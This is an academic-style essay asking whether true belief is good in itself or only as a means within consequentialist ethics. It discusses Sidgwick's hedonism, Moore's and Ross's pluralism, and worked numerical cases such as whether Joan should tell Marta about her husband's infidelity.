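# The Value of True Belief in Consequentialist Ethics: Good in Itself or Only as a Means?

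## What the question asks

Almost everyone agrees that true beliefs are often useful, but philosophers in ethics and epistemology, the study of knowledge and belief, disagree about whether such beliefs are also good in themselves. The disagreement matters most for consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong only because of how good their outcomes are. Consequentialists must say whether believing the truth is part of a good outcome or only a means to one.

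*True Belief is not Instrumentally Valuable* (Chase Wrenn, 2010) retells one of the debate's standard cases, which comes from the philosopher Stephen Stich. Harry has a 7:45 morning flight that will crash in the mountains. If he believes the correct departure time, he boards the plane and dies, but if he believes that it leaves at 8:45, he arrives too late and lives.

The case bears on three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that true belief is usually useful. The second is that true belief is always best overall. The third is that true belief is good in itself, so that a belief is better for being true even when its truth has no further effects. Harry's flight refutes the second claim but not the other two.

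Loewer (1993), in *The Value of Truth*, compared the usefulness of Harry's correct belief to that of a gamble at good odds. Suppose someone wins $1,000 if a card drawn at random is anything but an ace, and loses $1,000 if it is an ace. The bet is worth about $846 on average, and it was a good bet even if an ace turns up. Planes very rarely crash, so knowing the departure time was a good bet too. Harry's true belief also led to his death only because he didn't know the plane was in danger. The seminar notes *The Value of True Belief* (2011) point out that a true belief about the danger would have saved him. Stich (1991), in a summary of *The Fragmentation of Reason*, went much further and denied that true belief has value for most people, either in itself or as a means, but that argument rests on much more than Harry's case. Wrenn thinks that many true beliefs are useful, but not because they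 are true.

The claim that true belief is good in itself is compatible with some truths being better not believed. In *Truth is not (very) Intrinsically Valuable*, Wrenn considers an argument to the contrary. If truth were good in itself, the argument goes, it would be better to believe a truth "independently of all other considerations", but Harry is better off not believing one, and a dying person may have happier last days without knowing that they are the last. Wrenn replies that this confuses intrinsic value with overriding value. Truth's value is independent of other considerations if it does not derive from them, but they can still outweigh it. His reply is more telling because he is not defending truth's intrinsic value. He goes on to argue that truth is intrinsically neutral.

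A little notation helps. Let *t* be what a belief's truth adds to its value, and let *u* be the value of everything else about holding the belief. Those who call truth good in itself claim that *t* is greater than zero. Those who call it overriding claim that *t* + *u* for the true belief always beats *u* for the false one. In Harry's case the gap in *u* is the size of a life, so the overriding claim fails unless *t* is enormous, while *t* may still be positive. (Adding the two is a simplification, because some philosophers think that truth changes the worth of other goods instead of adding to them.)

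Philosophers often state the modest claim by saying that truth is good "other things being equal". Wrenn objects that other things cannot all be equal. If one person believes something and another believes its opposite on equally good grounds, something else must differ between them, perhaps their other beliefs or how they came to hold this one. He prefers to say that truth makes its own positive contribution, and that if a proposition's truth were the only thing to consider, it would be better to believe it than not.

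### Good in itself, good as a means

A thing has instrumental value if it helps to bring about something else that is good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* gives the example of cash hidden in a mattress, which is good only for what it can buy. Health is useful too, but people also want it for its own sake. A thing can have both kinds of value, so showing that true beliefs are useful does not settle whether they are also good in themselves.

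"Intrinsic" has two senses that matter here. Zimmerman and Bradley (2025), in *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*, record that philosophers use "in itself" and "for its own sake" interchangeably to describe intrinsic value. Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, argues that the phrases are not interchangeable, because whether a thing is good as an end or as a means is a separate question from whether it has its goodness in itself or from something outside it. On the strict usage that goes back to G. E. Moore, which *A Distinction in Value* (1999) describes, a thing has intrinsic value only if that value depends on its internal properties, and value as an end is called "final value".

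If we apply Moore's sense strictly, truth cannot make Harry's belief intrinsically better, because whether the belief is true depends on an airline's timetable, which is external to it. In *Value Theory*, Hurka adopts a looser sense, in which a state's intrinsic goodness may depend on its relations to other things. He argues that the choice between the two senses makes no substantive difference, since a claim made in one vocabulary can be restated in the other. In the looser sense, intrinsic value is much the same as final value, which is the value something has for its own sake, apart from what it leads to.

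### A theory of the good and a theory of the right

A consequentialist theory combines a theory of the good, which ranks outcomes as better or worse, with a theory of right action, which in the classic version tells people to choose the act with the best outcome. According to the entry on consequentialism in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the consequences of an act include the act itself and everything it causes. So if an act leaves someone with a true belief, her having that belief is part of the outcome, and the theory of the good has to assign it some value or none.

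The theory of the right alone does not determine whether true belief is good in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives the absurd example of someone who thinks that an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas. On a broad definition, this person is still a consequentialist. The disagreement about the value of true belief is therefore entirely about the theory of the good.

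Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good in itself and only suffering is bad in itself. Jeremy Bentham and Henry Sidgwick, two founders of utilitarianism, were hedonists, and Bentham concluded that pushpin, a simple game, is as good as poetry if it gives as much pleasure. Hedonists can count more than bodily sensation as pleasure. Hurka separates simple pleasures, like those of taste, from intentional ones, like being pleased that a friend got a promotion. But on ordinary hedonism, the pleasure about the promotion counts just as much if the friend did not get it. The truth of a belief matters to a hedonist only through its effects on how people feel.

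Preference theorists hold that what is good for people is getting what they want. R. M. Hare is a well-known defender of this view, according to the encyclopedia entry *Consequentialism* (2020). Hurka's example of how it departs from hedonism is Sigmund Freud, who at the end of his life refused painkillers to keep his mind clear for thinking. If the drugs would have given Freud a better balance of pleasure over pain, a hedonist has to say that he chose wrongly, but a preference theorist can say that clear thinking was better for him because he preferred it. On this view, truth is valuable because people want it, and someone who does not want it loses nothing by going without it. Many preference theorists count only informed preferences, the ones a person would have if they knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them, because someone might want to drink what is in a glass, thinking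 it is beer, when it is acid.

Pluralists hold that several things are good in themselves. Moore's theory, ideal utilitarianism, counts beauty and knowledge as well as pleasure, and other pluralists add friendship, freedom, justice or virtue. A pluralist who regards true belief as good in itself, or false belief as bad in itself, can object to a lie that causes no pain. But pluralists have to say how much of one good makes up for the loss of another, and some of them think that certain values cannot be compared.

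A philosopher can also give truth a role without counting true belief as good in itself. Hurka describes what he calls conditional goodness, as in the view that pleasure is good only when a virtuous person feels it. Similarly, one could hold that pleasure, achievement or love is worth more when it rests on a true belief, but that a true belief without any such good is worth nothing.

### What exactly is supposed to be good

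The claim that truth is good in itself is about beliefs, not the facts believed. Wrenn writes that more than a billion people live in absolute poverty. Someone who values truth need not think this is good, only that, given that the poverty exists, it is better to believe that it does than to deny it or have no view. According to the seminar notes, the epistemologist Ernest Sosa draws the same distinction, saying that people value truly believing that Venus orbits the Sun, not the fact that it does. Someone who believes that a dear friend is dying may badly want the belief to be false and still want to know it if it is true.

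True belief also differs from knowledge. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates observes that a traveller with a correct opinion about the road to Larissa gets there as surely as one who knows the way. Yet most people would prefer to know. The *Epistemic Value* entry contrasts Steve, who thinks the Yankees are a good baseball team because of their sharp pinstriped uniforms, with Yolanda, who thinks so because she has studied their statistics. Both are right, but Yolanda seems better placed. Sosa (2021), in *On veritism. Pritchard's veritism*, goes further, imagining that Big Brother brainwashes people into believing the whole *Encyclopedia Britannica*, every word of it true. They gain many true beliefs, but something has still gone wrong, even by the standards of someone who cares only about the quality of beliefs. Writers on ethics often use "truth" and "knowledge" interchangeably in their lists of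 goods. But an argument that persuades us because Yolanda understands baseball may give no support to the claim that Steve's lucky opinion is valuable.

A person's welfare is also distinct from the goodness of the world. Suppose a patient learns a painful fact about her past that she can do nothing with. One consequentialist may say that learning it was, in one respect, good for her. Another may say that it did nothing for her welfare but still made her life, or the world, better. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* calls theories welfarist when all the values they recognise concern individual welfare, and contrasts them with perfectionism, on which some states make a life good without necessarily benefiting the person who lives it. Either kind of theory can count true belief when ranking outcomes, so showing that a truth did not benefit the person who believed it does not show that it had no value.

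### Right in fact and right on the evidence

Suppose that on the night before the flight Harry phones a friend to ask when his plane leaves. The friend has looked it up. Harry will die if she says 7:45 and live if she says 8:45. The objectively right act is the one that in fact has the best outcome, and the subjectively right act is the one with the best expected outcome given the agent's evidence. On any theory of the good that counts Harry's death as a great loss, saying 8:45 is objectively right, but saying 7:45 is subjectively right.

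Some invented numbers show why. Catching the flight is worth 1 unit to Harry, missing it is worth 0, and dying in a crash is a loss of 100,000. If the friend's evidence puts the chance of a crash at one in ten million, the expected loss from a crash is 0.01, so the expected value of telling Harry the truth is about 0.99. Telling the truth is therefore subjectively right, even though it is objectively wrong. Loewer makes a parallel distinction for beliefs. If a person thinks a coin has a 0.6 chance of landing heads when the real chance is 0.3, it is rational for her to bet on heads, although her best policy would be to bet on tails.

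The coin example treats belief as a matter of degree. A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 for certainty that something is false to 1 for certainty that it is true. Accuracy is how close a credence comes to 1 if the proposition is true, or to 0 if it is false. One common measure, the Brier score, squares the gap between the credence and that value. If the plane leaves at 7:45 and Harry's credence that it does is 0.9, the gap is 0.1 and the penalty is 0.01. If his credence is 0.1, the gap is 0.9 and the penalty is 0.81. Accuracy is a graded version of true belief, so the question whether it is good to believe truly becomes whether it is good to be more accurate. As before, the more accurate credence is the one that gets Harry on the plane.

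### A standard for beliefs need not be a good

Many epistemologists hold that accuracy is the only thing of final *epistemic* value, a position the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* calls veritism. Sosa's work shows why this position does not answer the ethical question.

Sosa observes that people evaluate things in many domains, each with its own fundamental value. Coffee tasters, for example, judge beans and brewing by whether they yield a good cup. Grimm (2008), in *Epistemic Normativity*, explains the idea with the example of an assassin, whose choice of rifle is good or bad relative to the goal of killing the target. He adds that a person who has come to abhor guns may remain the best judge of a good shot. Someone can therefore apply a standard well without thinking that what meets it is worth having. Sosa treats the evaluation of beliefs in the same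 way. True belief is the fundamental value of the domain, and it explains why other things, such as good evidence, count as merits in a belief. He leaves open whether true belief is good outside the domain: "Truth may or may not be intrinsically valuable absolutely, who knows?" The seminar notes draw a parallel with the phrase "financially wise". People judge whether a decision is financially wise by the end of making money, though money is not good for its own sake.

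A consequentialist ranks outcomes by value as such, so she needs a further premise to get from "truth is the basic standard for beliefs" to "an outcome with more true belief in it is better". Some philosophers think that Sosa's agnosticism leaves out something important. The *Epistemic Value* entry raises the worry that people can opt out of judging coffee but do not seem able to opt out of judging beliefs. Grimm argues that the "should" in judgements about beliefs is binding, so someone who admits that her belief is a mere guess has a reason to reconsider it, even if she does not care about the truth of the matter. He traces this reason to other people, who may one day depend on her for information, rather than to the intrinsic value of truth. A hedonist could accept that explanation.

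Perrine (2021), in *Conceptions of Epistemic Value*, goes further and argues that epistemic value is a kind of value as such. He reasons that if it were not, a person who cared nothing for it would be making no mistake, and he thinks she would be. If he is right, anything that has epistemic value has value as such. But Perrine uses the claim that true belief has epistemic value only as an illustration and does not defend it, so his argument does not establish that true belief has value as such.

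The four views give true belief these roles:

| View | What is good in itself | Role of true belief |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Pleasure, and nothing else | A means: it matters only through its effects on pleasure and suffering |
| Pluralism that lists truth | Several things, true belief or knowledge among them | A good of its own, which other goods can outweigh |
| Truth as a condition | Goods such as pleasure, achievement or love | It changes how much those goods are worth |
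| Preference theory | People's getting what they want, or would want if informed | Good for people so far as they want it, or as a means to other things they want |

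## Truth only as a means: the hedonist view

Sidgwick's *Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, contains the classic argument for valuing truth only as a means to happiness. He was opposing people who counted knowledge, beauty, freedom and virtue as "ideal goods", worth having alongside happiness.

Before Sidgwick considers knowledge, he argues that bodily processes, taken as mere movements of matter, are neither good nor bad, so whatever is ultimately good about human life must lie in consciousness. But not all consciousness is good, because some of it is painful. A martyr may have a duty to endure torture, but Sidgwick thinks hardly any modern person would call those hours desirable in themselves. What is ultimately good must therefore be desirable consciousness. The remaining question is whether anything besides pleasure makes consciousness desirable, and knowing the truth is an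 obvious candidate.

### Taking a piece of knowledge apart

Sidgwick distinguishes the mental event of thinking something from the feeling that comes with it and from the relation between the thought and its object that makes the thought true. When an astronomer realises that Venus orbits the Sun, for example, the feeling might be satisfaction, and the object is Venus. Sidgwick says that the mental event, considered apart from the feeling and the relation, is "quite neutral in respect of desirability".

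A defender of truth can accept all of this. Sidgwick has set aside the truth of the astronomer's thought, leaving only the mental event, which would have been the same if Venus did not orbit the Sun. People who value true belief never claimed that this event alone was good. The point counts only against those who locate the value of knowledge inside the mind, and some philosophers resist it even there. Van der Deijl, for example, argues in *Is pleasure all that is good about experience?* (2019) that experience has value beyond the pleasure in it.

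Sidgwick then turns to people who would rather face a painful truth than half-rely on "generally accredited fictions", even when they expect no later benefit from it. He argues that they want a relation between their mind and the world, not the experience of knowing, since the pain in that experience outweighs the satisfaction. If they later learned that their supposed truth was false, he says, they would think they had chosen wrongly. But if they had been choosing between two passing experiences, no later discovery could show that the choice was wrong.

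Suppose Ana grew up believing that her grandfather was a war hero. A historian shows her papers suggesting that he was an informer, and she decides to believe them and bear the shame. Ten years later she learns that the papers are forgeries. Ana will think that she gave up her comfort for nothing, although the discovery doesn't change how those ten years felt. By contrast, if a man chooses a warm bath over a cold one, nothing he later learns about the world could show that the warm bath felt worse.

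Ana's regret shows that she wanted something beyond her experience at the time. It shows that she wanted truth itself only if we add Sidgwick's further condition that she expected no later effects from knowing. Without that condition, she might have wanted truth only as a means, just as a patient who regrets taking a useless pill wanted the pill only as a means to health.

With that condition in place, Sidgwick concedes that some people value truth for its own sake. He writes that we have "actual experience of such preferences", and that their ultimate object is more than consciousness. So he can't dismiss Ana as confusing the pleasure of knowing with its worth. If only what people want mattered, as on a simple preference theory, her preference would be nearly enough to make truth good for her. But Sidgwick thinks people can want something for its own sake that isn't worth wanting for its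 own sake, so he has to show that truth is such a thing.

### The cool hour

His main argument appeals to calm reflection. He thinks that when we "sit down in a cool hour", a phrase he takes from the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler, we can justify the importance we give to truth or beauty only by the happiness they lead to. The relation between a mind and a fact, apart from the consciousness that accompanies and results from it, seems to him no more desirable than a material object unrelated to any conscious being. In the notation of the previous section, he thinks *t* is zero.

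Sidgwick presents this as how things seem to him ("to me at least it seems clear after reflection"). Someone who reflects just as calmly and still thinks that Ana is better off knowing has made no error in reasoning. Mendola (2006) argues in *Intuitive hedonism* that common-sense intuition on balance supports hedonism, although most philosophers think it shows hedonism to be obviously false.

The comparison with material objects doesn't help Sidgwick much, because he says himself, in an earlier passage, that knowledge can exist only in minds. A rock on a dead planet has no connection with anyone's consciousness, but a true belief always belongs to someone. So a person can agree that nothing matters apart from conscious beings and still think it matters whether those beings are deceived.

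G. E. Moore gave the most direct reply to Sidgwick in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He denied even that everything good must involve a mind. He imagined two worlds that no one will ever see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth, and thought it better that the beautiful one exist. Many readers will hesitate to accept this, but the case for true belief being good in itself doesn't depend on it.

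Moore's objection to Sidgwick's method of subtraction is stronger. Sidgwick finds that knowing the truth seems worthless once we remove the feelings that go with it, and he infers that all the value was in the feelings. Moore replies that this does not follow because the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, which he calls the principle of organic relations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that understanding something without enjoyment is worth 0, enjoyment without understanding is worth 1, and enjoying one's understanding is worth 10. Sidgwick would then be right that understanding alone is worth nothing, but enjoyment alone would account for only 1 of the 10.

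Moore also complains that Sidgwick isolates knowledge and beauty from pleasure but never isolates pleasure from everything else. Moore thinks no one can suppose that being conscious of pleasure and nothing else would be very desirable, however great the pleasure. He quotes Plato's *Philebus*, where Socrates offers Protarchus a life of the greatest pleasures without memory, knowledge or true opinion. Protarchus could not remember having been pleased, expect pleasure, or even think that he was pleased now. Socrates calls this the life of an oyster, and Protarchus concedes.

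A hedonist has a decent answer to the oyster example. Much of our pleasure comes from memory and expectation, so it is hard to imagine losing them without imagining a duller life, and our reluctance to live like the oyster may just be reluctance to lose pleasure. The argument about wholes and parts is harder to answer because it concerns which inferences are valid. But it shows only that truth *could* add to the value of a larger whole. To show that it does, Moore needs a further judgement like the one he makes about beauty, that enjoying the contemplation of beauty is worth immeasurably more than mere consciousness of pleasure. The best-known attempt to draw out such a judgement about truth is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies a lifetime of pleasant illusions.

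### Does honour follow usefulness?

Sidgwick also appeals to ordinary opinion, though he admits it can't settle the matter, since some cultivated people do treat knowledge as an end. He says people are most impressed by knowledge when it has proved useful, and tend to complain of wasted effort when research seems to produce nothing. When people seriously question whether some research is legitimate, as they did in his day over vivisection (experiments on live animals), both sides generally argue in terms of happiness and suffering.

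People admire work in cosmology and pure mathematics even when it has no practical use, as with measuring the age of the universe. This seems to count against the hedonist view. Sidgwick replies that knowledge that was fruitless for a long time has often turned out to be useful. Number theory, for example, became the basis of much modern encryption. He adds that work in one field can help explain a remote one. Even a branch of science without such indirect uses gives the inquirer the "refined and innocent pleasures of curiosity" and maintains habits of mind that are likely to produce useful knowledge elsewhere.

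These answers explain why a hedonist should have some respect for cosmology, but not why people respect it as much as they do. If honour closely followed usefulness, the engineers whose sewers protected whole cities from cholera would be more famous than Copernicus. A hedonist may reply that Copernicus is famous for his brilliance, not for the worth of knowing that the Earth moves. If so, fame is a poor guide to the worth of knowledge in general, including in the cases that favour Sidgwick. His list of indirect benefits also makes his claim hard to refute, because nearly every truth that people admire will bring one of them.

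Moore also doubted that people praise things in proportion to the pleasure they bring. He thought Sidgwick's examples support at most the much weaker claim that people call a thing good only if it brings more pleasure than pain. Even a perfect match between praise and pleasure would only make pleasure a reliable sign of what is good, because in our world the greatest pleasure might just happen to come, generally, with the greatest quantity of other goods.

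Moore admitted that this would be a strange coincidence, and some hedonists have made it their main argument. In *Because it feels good*, Moen (2012) raises what he calls the cluster challenge, which is that knowledge, freedom, virtue and the other supposed goods consistently serve as means to pleasure or to relief from pain. If they were good independently of pleasure, one might expect at least a few to have nothing to do with it. Pluralists can answer that people tend to enjoy what they already think worthwhile, so that a mathematician takes pleasure in a proof partly because she thinks it worth having. This doesn't explain why knowledge of germs spares people pain whether or not they value it. But that is easy to explain, because accurate information would help with almost any aim whether or not it was also good in itself.

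### Trading truth against happiness

Sidgwick ends by challenging anyone who denies that happiness is the only ultimate good to say how to weigh the other goods against one another and against happiness. In practice, people have to decide whether to pursue truth or beauty, and how far to go when the pursuit will cause pain to humans or animals. He concludes that hedonism is correct only after reporting that he has found no systematic answer "deserving of serious consideration" and could not construct one.

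The challenge is especially awkward for consequentialists, because their theory of right action depends on a ranking of outcomes. Suppose a pluralist measures an outcome by adding up pleasure, subtracting suffering, and adding an amount *w* for each important true belief. If she has no idea what *w* is, she can't say whether to tell a patient an upsetting truth. But she may not need an exact figure. If she is confident that *w* is between 2 and 5 units, she can say that the truth is worth telling if it causes 1 unit of suffering, but not if it causes 10. She has no answer when it causes between 2 and 5 units, which is a gap in her theory, but setting *w* at zero to fill the gap would ignore what she is confident of. Hurka similarly denies that the facts about value must fit "some pre-conceived ideal of austerity".

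Hedonists also have a weighing problem. They must compare the pleasure of a good meal with that of understanding a proof, and both with the pain of a migraine, often in different people. Calling the first two "pleasure" does not supply a unit. Moen argues that pleasure and pain are opposite poles of one dimension along which all experiences vary, which would make any two of them comparable in principle. Philosophers still argue about whether pleasures have that much in common, and Andrew Moore (2026) reviewed recent versions of the dispute in a conference paper. Even if Moen is right, hedonists would still need a way to measure where each experience falls on that dimension.

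Preference theorists can also compare goods on a common scale, by how strongly people want them, and truth counts on that scale whenever people want it. So someone who accepts Sidgwick's demand for a single standard doesn't have to become a hedonist.

### Hedonism today

Hedonism has few defenders among present-day philosophers. Bramble (2016), who offers a new defence of it, lists Fred Feldman, Roger Crisp, Chris Heathwood and Ben Bradley as notable exceptions. Bradley, who wrote the chapter on hedonism in *The Oxford Handbook of Normative Ethics* (2026), defends the view in *Well-Being and Death* (2009) that pleasure, rather than achievement or the satisfaction of desire, makes a life go well. Suppose the papers about Ana's grandfather had been genuine. On Bradley's view, believing them would still have done her no good unless it led to more pleasure or less pain, even though she wanted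 the truth and got it.

This view concerns only welfare, but hedonist consequentialists need Sidgwick's wider claim about everything that is ultimately good. Sinhababu's position in *Pleasure is goodness; morality is universal* would establish that claim, because if pleasure simply is goodness, true belief can't be good in itself.

In *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004), Feldman treats pleasure as an attitude, that of being pleased about something, and shows how to build different versions of hedonism on this basis, including one equivalent to Moore's theory. That version escapes Moore's objections, but it is far from the hedonism of Sidgwick, who held that only how a pleasure feels can affect its worth.

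Philosophers also dispute whether pleasure itself has intrinsic value. Broi (2026), in *The Subjectivity Argument against the Intrinsic Value of Pleasure*, discusses the argument that pleasure essentially involves the subject's own attitudes, such as wanting or liking, and that its value is therefore subjective. If that is correct, hedonists lose an advantage over those who think true belief is good in itself. Pleasure would be valuable because people favour it, and Sidgwick admitted that some people favour truth for its own sake.

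### Loving truth as if it were an end

Although Sidgwick thinks that truth is good only as a means, he advises people to pursue it for its own sake. Some pleasures come only to people who want something other than pleasure. A researcher who keeps asking whether she is enjoying herself will not become absorbed in her problem, and much of the enjoyment comes from that absorption. People also work more effectively when they concentrate on a limited aim, and Sidgwick thinks that a fully happy life needs interests beyond happiness. The disinterested pursuit of truth therefore produces happiness both through what researchers find and through the search. He calls this pursuit rational "indirectly and secondarily", because happiness still determines how much time and effort a person or society should devote to it.

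A person can want truth for its own sake while believing that it isn't good for its own sake. People do something similar when they play games. A chess player can badly want to win without thinking that her winning makes the world better, and she would enjoy the game less if she didn't care.

A hedonist who has learned to care about truth for its own sake may find it hard to know when to stop pursuing it. A physiologist, for example, may be slow to notice that his animals' pain outweighs the good his discoveries are likely to do. To check, he would have to go back to calculating pleasures and pains, which he had good hedonist reasons to stop doing. Sidgwick accepted that the thoughts that best guide a life can differ from the standard for judging it. He even thought that utilitarians might sometimes have to keep their moral theory secret.

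Schubert's *The Utilitarian Truth-Seeker* defends a similar devotion to truth on different grounds. Utilitarians try to do as much good as possible, so they have to compare very different projects, such as education with malaria prevention, or voting reform with action on climate change. Because they care equally about distant people and future generations, they also have to estimate effects that are especially hard to predict. They must do all this despite vanity, stubbornness and attachment to their pet hypotheses. Schubert points out that utilitarians rarely face anything like the trolley problem, in which someone must kill one person to save five, but need to be honest about evidence all the time. On this view, truth is a means, but one of "incredibly great" value.

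Schubert's argument gives the strongest reason to care about truths that would change what someone does, such as whether a malaria programme works, and little reason to care about truths in cosmology. Sidgwick's argument covers cosmology too, because it also counts the pleasures of curiosity and the habits of mind that inquiry maintains.

A commenter on Schubert's post objected that utilitarians are not special in this respect. Every plausible moral theory includes some duty to help others, and anyone with such a duty needs to know what helps. Kantians must also find out what really motivates them, which Kant thought extremely difficult. Aristotelians need to understand human flourishing and learn to see what each situation calls for without fixed rules, which can take a lifetime.

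The objection shows that other theories also require truth-seeking, but theories differ in how much research they demand into how to help. If one charity does ten times as much good per dollar as another, a theory with a limited duty to help may allow a donor to choose either, while a utilitarian has to find out which is better, and then whether a third is better still. Schubert's advice to utilitarians therefore remains sound. It gives no special support to hedonism, though, because a pluralist who also wants to do the most good has the same reasons to seek the truth and can also believe that true belief is good in itself.

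## True belief as a good of its own: the pluralist view

Pluralists who count truth among the goods hold that a true belief makes an outcome better whatever else goes with it. W. D. Ross gave the best-known argument for this in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He imagined two universes with equal amounts of virtue and pleasure, where pleasure goes to the virtuous to the same degree. In one, people understand far more about the world and its laws. Ross thought nobody could doubt that this universe is better, and since nothing else differs, the understanding must make it better.

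Ross concluded that four things are good in themselves: virtue, pleasure, the allocation of pleasure to the virtuous, and knowledge. He added "right opinion", meaning correct belief that falls short of knowledge, as a lesser good of the same kind as knowledge.

Ross did not think that these goods matter equally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross*, he held that "no amount of pleasure is equal to any amount of virtue". But he thought that knowledge, as a mere condition of the intellect, is no better than pleasure. According to the same entry, he ranked a piece of knowledge above pleasure only if it partly fulfils a desire for knowledge, because he counted that desire as virtuous. So a scientist's discovery outranks the pleasure of a good dinner because she wanted to know. Someone who picks up the same fact from a quiz show she is half watching also gains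 something good, but it is no better than the pleasure of the dinner.

In *Foundations of Ethics* (1939), Ross raised intellectual activity to the same rank as virtue. Skelton (2024), in *Heterarchy and Hierarchy in Ross's Theories of the Right and the Good*, reads him as holding that producing either one always takes precedence over producing pleasure for others. Skelton objects that a large reduction in suffering must sometimes justify a small loss of a higher good. He imagines a philanthropist who could persuade rich acquaintances to give large sums to effective charities, but whose own character would slightly decline as a result. The objection is just as strong for knowledge. If the ranking covers relief from suffering as well as pleasure, as Skelton assumes, someone who could either help a friend finish a proof or help to end a famine would have to choose the proof. Pluralists don't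 need this ranking, since the two universes show at most that understanding has some value.

### One list of goods, two theories of right action

Ross agreed with pluralist consequentialists about much of what is good, but denied that acts are right only because of how much good they produce. *David Ross, Ideal Utilitarianism, and the Intrinsic Value of Acts* (Orsi 2012) discusses Ross's main example, in which keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good and breaking it 1,001. If nothing else matters, a consequentialist has to recommend breaking it. Ross thought that a promise creates a duty of its own, which one extra unit of good cannot outweigh, though a much larger gain can. In *What Makes Right Actions Right*, he says that he would break a trivial engagement to prevent a serious accident.

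Truth therefore matters in two ways in Ross's theory. Knowledge and right opinion are among the goods that people have a duty to produce. Ross also thought that lying is wrong because anyone who enters a conversation implicitly promises not to lie.

In his short book *Ethics* (1913), Hastings Rashdall combined a pluralist list of goods with a consequentialist theory of right action. He called the result ideal utilitarianism. On this view, an act is right if it tends to promote the greatest good for humanity, which includes morality, intellectual and aesthetic good, affection and pleasure. Rashdall rejected absolute rules about truth-telling because they conflict with other rules. Blurting out bad news to a sick man may kill him, so "speak the truth" and "save life" cannot both be absolute, and one has to weigh the patient's knowledge against his life.

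Rashdall argued that people often prefer an intellectual pleasure to a sensual one without thinking it more pleasant, so they must value something in it besides the pleasure. He took this to be the intellectual activity. But his argument supports pluralism in general more than it supports the value of true belief. One of his examples is reading *Hamlet*, which people don't read for historical facts. Someone could agree with him about *Hamlet* and still hold that a brilliant false theory is as good to think about as a true one.

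### Putting truth into the sum

If happiness and truth are the only goods, the pluralist's sum from the previous section gives an outcome the total value

*V* = *H* + *w* × *T*

where *H* is everyone's pleasure minus everyone's suffering, *T* is the number of important true beliefs that people hold, and *w*, as before, is what one of them is worth in units of happiness.

Suppose Marta believes that her late husband was faithful to her. Her friend Joan finds letters showing that he was not. Marta will never find out unless Joan tells her, and knowing would not change anything she does. Telling her would reduce happiness by 6 units and give her one important true belief, worth *w*, so total value would change by *w* − 6. Telling her is wrong if *w* is 4, because the total falls by 2, and right if *w* is 10, because the total rises by 4.

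The answer also depends on choices that the formula leaves open. If a false belief is as bad as a true one is good, Joan would be removing a bad thing as well as adding a good one, so the gain would be 2*w* and telling Marta would be right even when *w* is 4. But Moore thought that pain is a far worse evil than pleasure is a good. If suffering counts double, Marta's grief subtracts 12 units, and even a *w* of 10 isn't enough to make telling her right.

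Suppose Joan also thinks there is only a 0.8 chance that the letters are genuine. If they are forgeries, telling Marta would replace a true belief with a false one. The expected gain is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of a true belief. With *w* at 8, that is worth 4.8 units, less than the 6 units of grief. Telling Marta is therefore subjectively wrong, although it is objectively right if the letters are genuine, since 8 is more than 6. Joan would do best to check the letters first.

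Suppose that Marta asks Joan whether her husband was faithful. Joan is sure that the letters are genuine, and *w* is 4, so a lie would produce 2 more units of good than the truth. On Rashdall's theory, Joan should lie unless further effects, such as a loss of trust, outweigh this difference. Ross could accept the same figures and still think that Joan should answer truthfully, because 2 units may be too little to justify breaking her implicit promise not to lie.

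Consequentialists can avoid this disagreement by counting the lie as bad in itself. Ross rejected this kind of move, holding that a right act, apart from its motive, makes "no addition to the sum of values in the universe", though Orsi finds his reasons inconclusive. Even if acts can have intrinsic value, their value would be separate from the value of true belief. Joan's lie would be bad even if Marta did not believe it, and Marta's mistake would be no worse if it came from a lie than if it came from a misread letter.

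Hurka describes another way in which non-consequentialists can give weight to truth. They can recognise a duty not to destroy a good such as knowledge. This duty is separate from the duty to promote that good, and stronger. Someone with that duty must not deceive Marta to enlighten two strangers, whereas a consequentialist who adds up true beliefs might have to.

### True belief, knowledge or understanding

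The formula counts true beliefs, but Ross's universes differ in how much people understand. He also ranked right opinion below knowledge, for two reasons. Knowledge, as he defined it, is a direct grasp of a fact or of how other facts make it necessary, while opinion always rests partly on causes such as wishes, hopes and fears. Knowledge also brings certainty, which opinion lacks.

David Phillips, a recent commentator on Ross, objects that careful opinion need not rest on wishful thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who uses the best polling data to reach a credence of 0.84 that a politician will win a by-election, which the politician then wins. This opinion shows no intellectual fault. Ross could reply that it still lacks complete conviction, but by that standard little of what people ordinarily call knowledge would count as knowledge. Marta could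 not know that her husband was unfaithful even with the letters in her hand, because they might be forged.

Most philosophers now use a weaker notion of knowledge, which doesn't require certainty but excludes luck. Suppose a woman glances at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. She gets the right time, but most philosophers would say she doesn't know it, while her neighbour, who reads a working clock, does. It is hard to explain why the neighbour's belief is better. The neighbour's clock is more reliable, but a reliable clock is valuable because it gives the right time, and both women already have the right time. Linda Zagzebski compared this to the way a good cup of espresso tastes no better for having come from a reliable machine. Epistemologists call this difficulty the swamping problem.

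One answer is that knowledge is a kind of achievement. Hurka points out that the two have a similar structure. In knowledge, a mind matches the world, and in achievement, the world comes to match someone's goal. If one gust of wind blows an arrow off course and another blows it back, the archer hits the target but has not achieved much. The woman with the stopped clock is likewise right by luck. On this view, truth is necessary, but reaching it through one's own ability has the higher value.

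A hedonist can explain the preference for knowledge more simply. In the *Meno*, Socrates says that true opinions tend to run away unless people tie them down by working out the reason for them. Someone who knows why a road leads to Larissa will not turn back when a stranger says it doesn't. Knowledge is therefore usually a better means than lucky true belief, whether or not it is better in itself.

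If knowledge is better in itself than right opinion, Joan has to consider how she tells Marta as well as whether to tell her. Suppose right opinion is worth 4 and knowledge is worth 10. If Joan dropped a hint that led Marta to guess the truth on weak grounds, it would cause 6 units of grief and change the total by −6 + 4 = −2. If she showed Marta the letters, it would cause 8 units of grief but change the total by −8 + 10 = +2. The hint is therefore worse than either silence or full disclosure.

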